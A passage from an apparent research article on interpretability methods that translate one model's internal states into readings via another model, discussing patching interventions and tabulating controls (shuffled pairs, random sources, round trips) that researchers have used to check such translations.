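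The intervention therefore has to change the named content while keeping fixed whatever usually appears with it. One way to do this is patching, in which the researcher takes the source model's state for an angry refund request and inserts it into the run for a polite one, at the same layer and matching positions. If the source represents anger there and uses it, its output should change accordingly, for example by describing the customer differently, and the translated reading should change too. If only the reading changes, the state contains a difference that the source doesn't use for that output. If neither changes, "angry" probably came from the translator.

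A failed replacement is harder to interpret than a successful one because the source model may store the same content at several positions, so replacing the state at one of them may not be enough.

Most published causal tests between models intervene in the receiver. These tests can show that a translated vector is meaningful to the receiver, but not that the source model uses it. The receiver may also supply part of the result. When Murphy and Brostow added a translated vector for a new object to a photo in Qwen3-VL, the model's answers to questions about attributes changed to fit the new object in 74% of cases. The vector may have carried those attributes, or the receiver may have inferred them from the object's identity. Vectors that replace one object with another still made the model name the new object in 26% of tests on plain grey images, so part of their effect doesn't depend on a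 suitable image.

### Which controls researchers have used

The table lists published uses of these controls with maps between models, which are language models except where noted. The studies used the controls to test translation or steering, not layer-by-layer readings.

| Control | Error it can detect | Error it can miss | Published use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomly initialized source | Success that needs no training | Associations with learned content | Hugging Face repository; Murphy and Brostow (image classifiers, layers only) |
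| Current-token baseline | Passing on only the last word read | Associations with earlier words | Hugging Face repository |
| Shuffled pairs | Overfitting and default words | Real correlations in text | Armstrong and colleagues; Murphy and Brostow |
| Words left out of the fit | Memorized word pairs | Associations through related words | Murphy and Brostow |
| New kinds of text | Constant errors, reliance on one kind of text | Correlations found in most text | Hugging Face repository; Armstrong and colleagues |
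| Broken correlations | Added associations | Associations nobody suspected | None found |
| Limited translator | New nonlinear combinations | Linear associations | Most studies, through linear maps or rotations |
| Round trip | Lost content | Added content | Chen and colleagues |
| Intervention in the source | Content the source does not use | Associations, if the edit also changes related content | Puri and colleagues, in part |

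Puri and colleagues come closest to running the last control, because they steered Llama, which would be the source model in a translated reading. But they did not check whether a concept that appeared in a reading of a Llama state affected Llama's output on the prompt that produced the state.

Chen and colleagues do not report results for a randomly initialized source, shuffled pairs or a current-token baseline. Their models came from the same families, so we can learn little from their results about how much a translator adds between less similar models.

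Common controls would mostly miss the false reading in the shop example. The real source would do better than an untrained source or shuffled pairs, the translator is already linear, and the round trip is perfect. Reliably showing that the source never represented the customer's mood would require data in which refunds and anger occur separately, or an intervention that changes one without the other.
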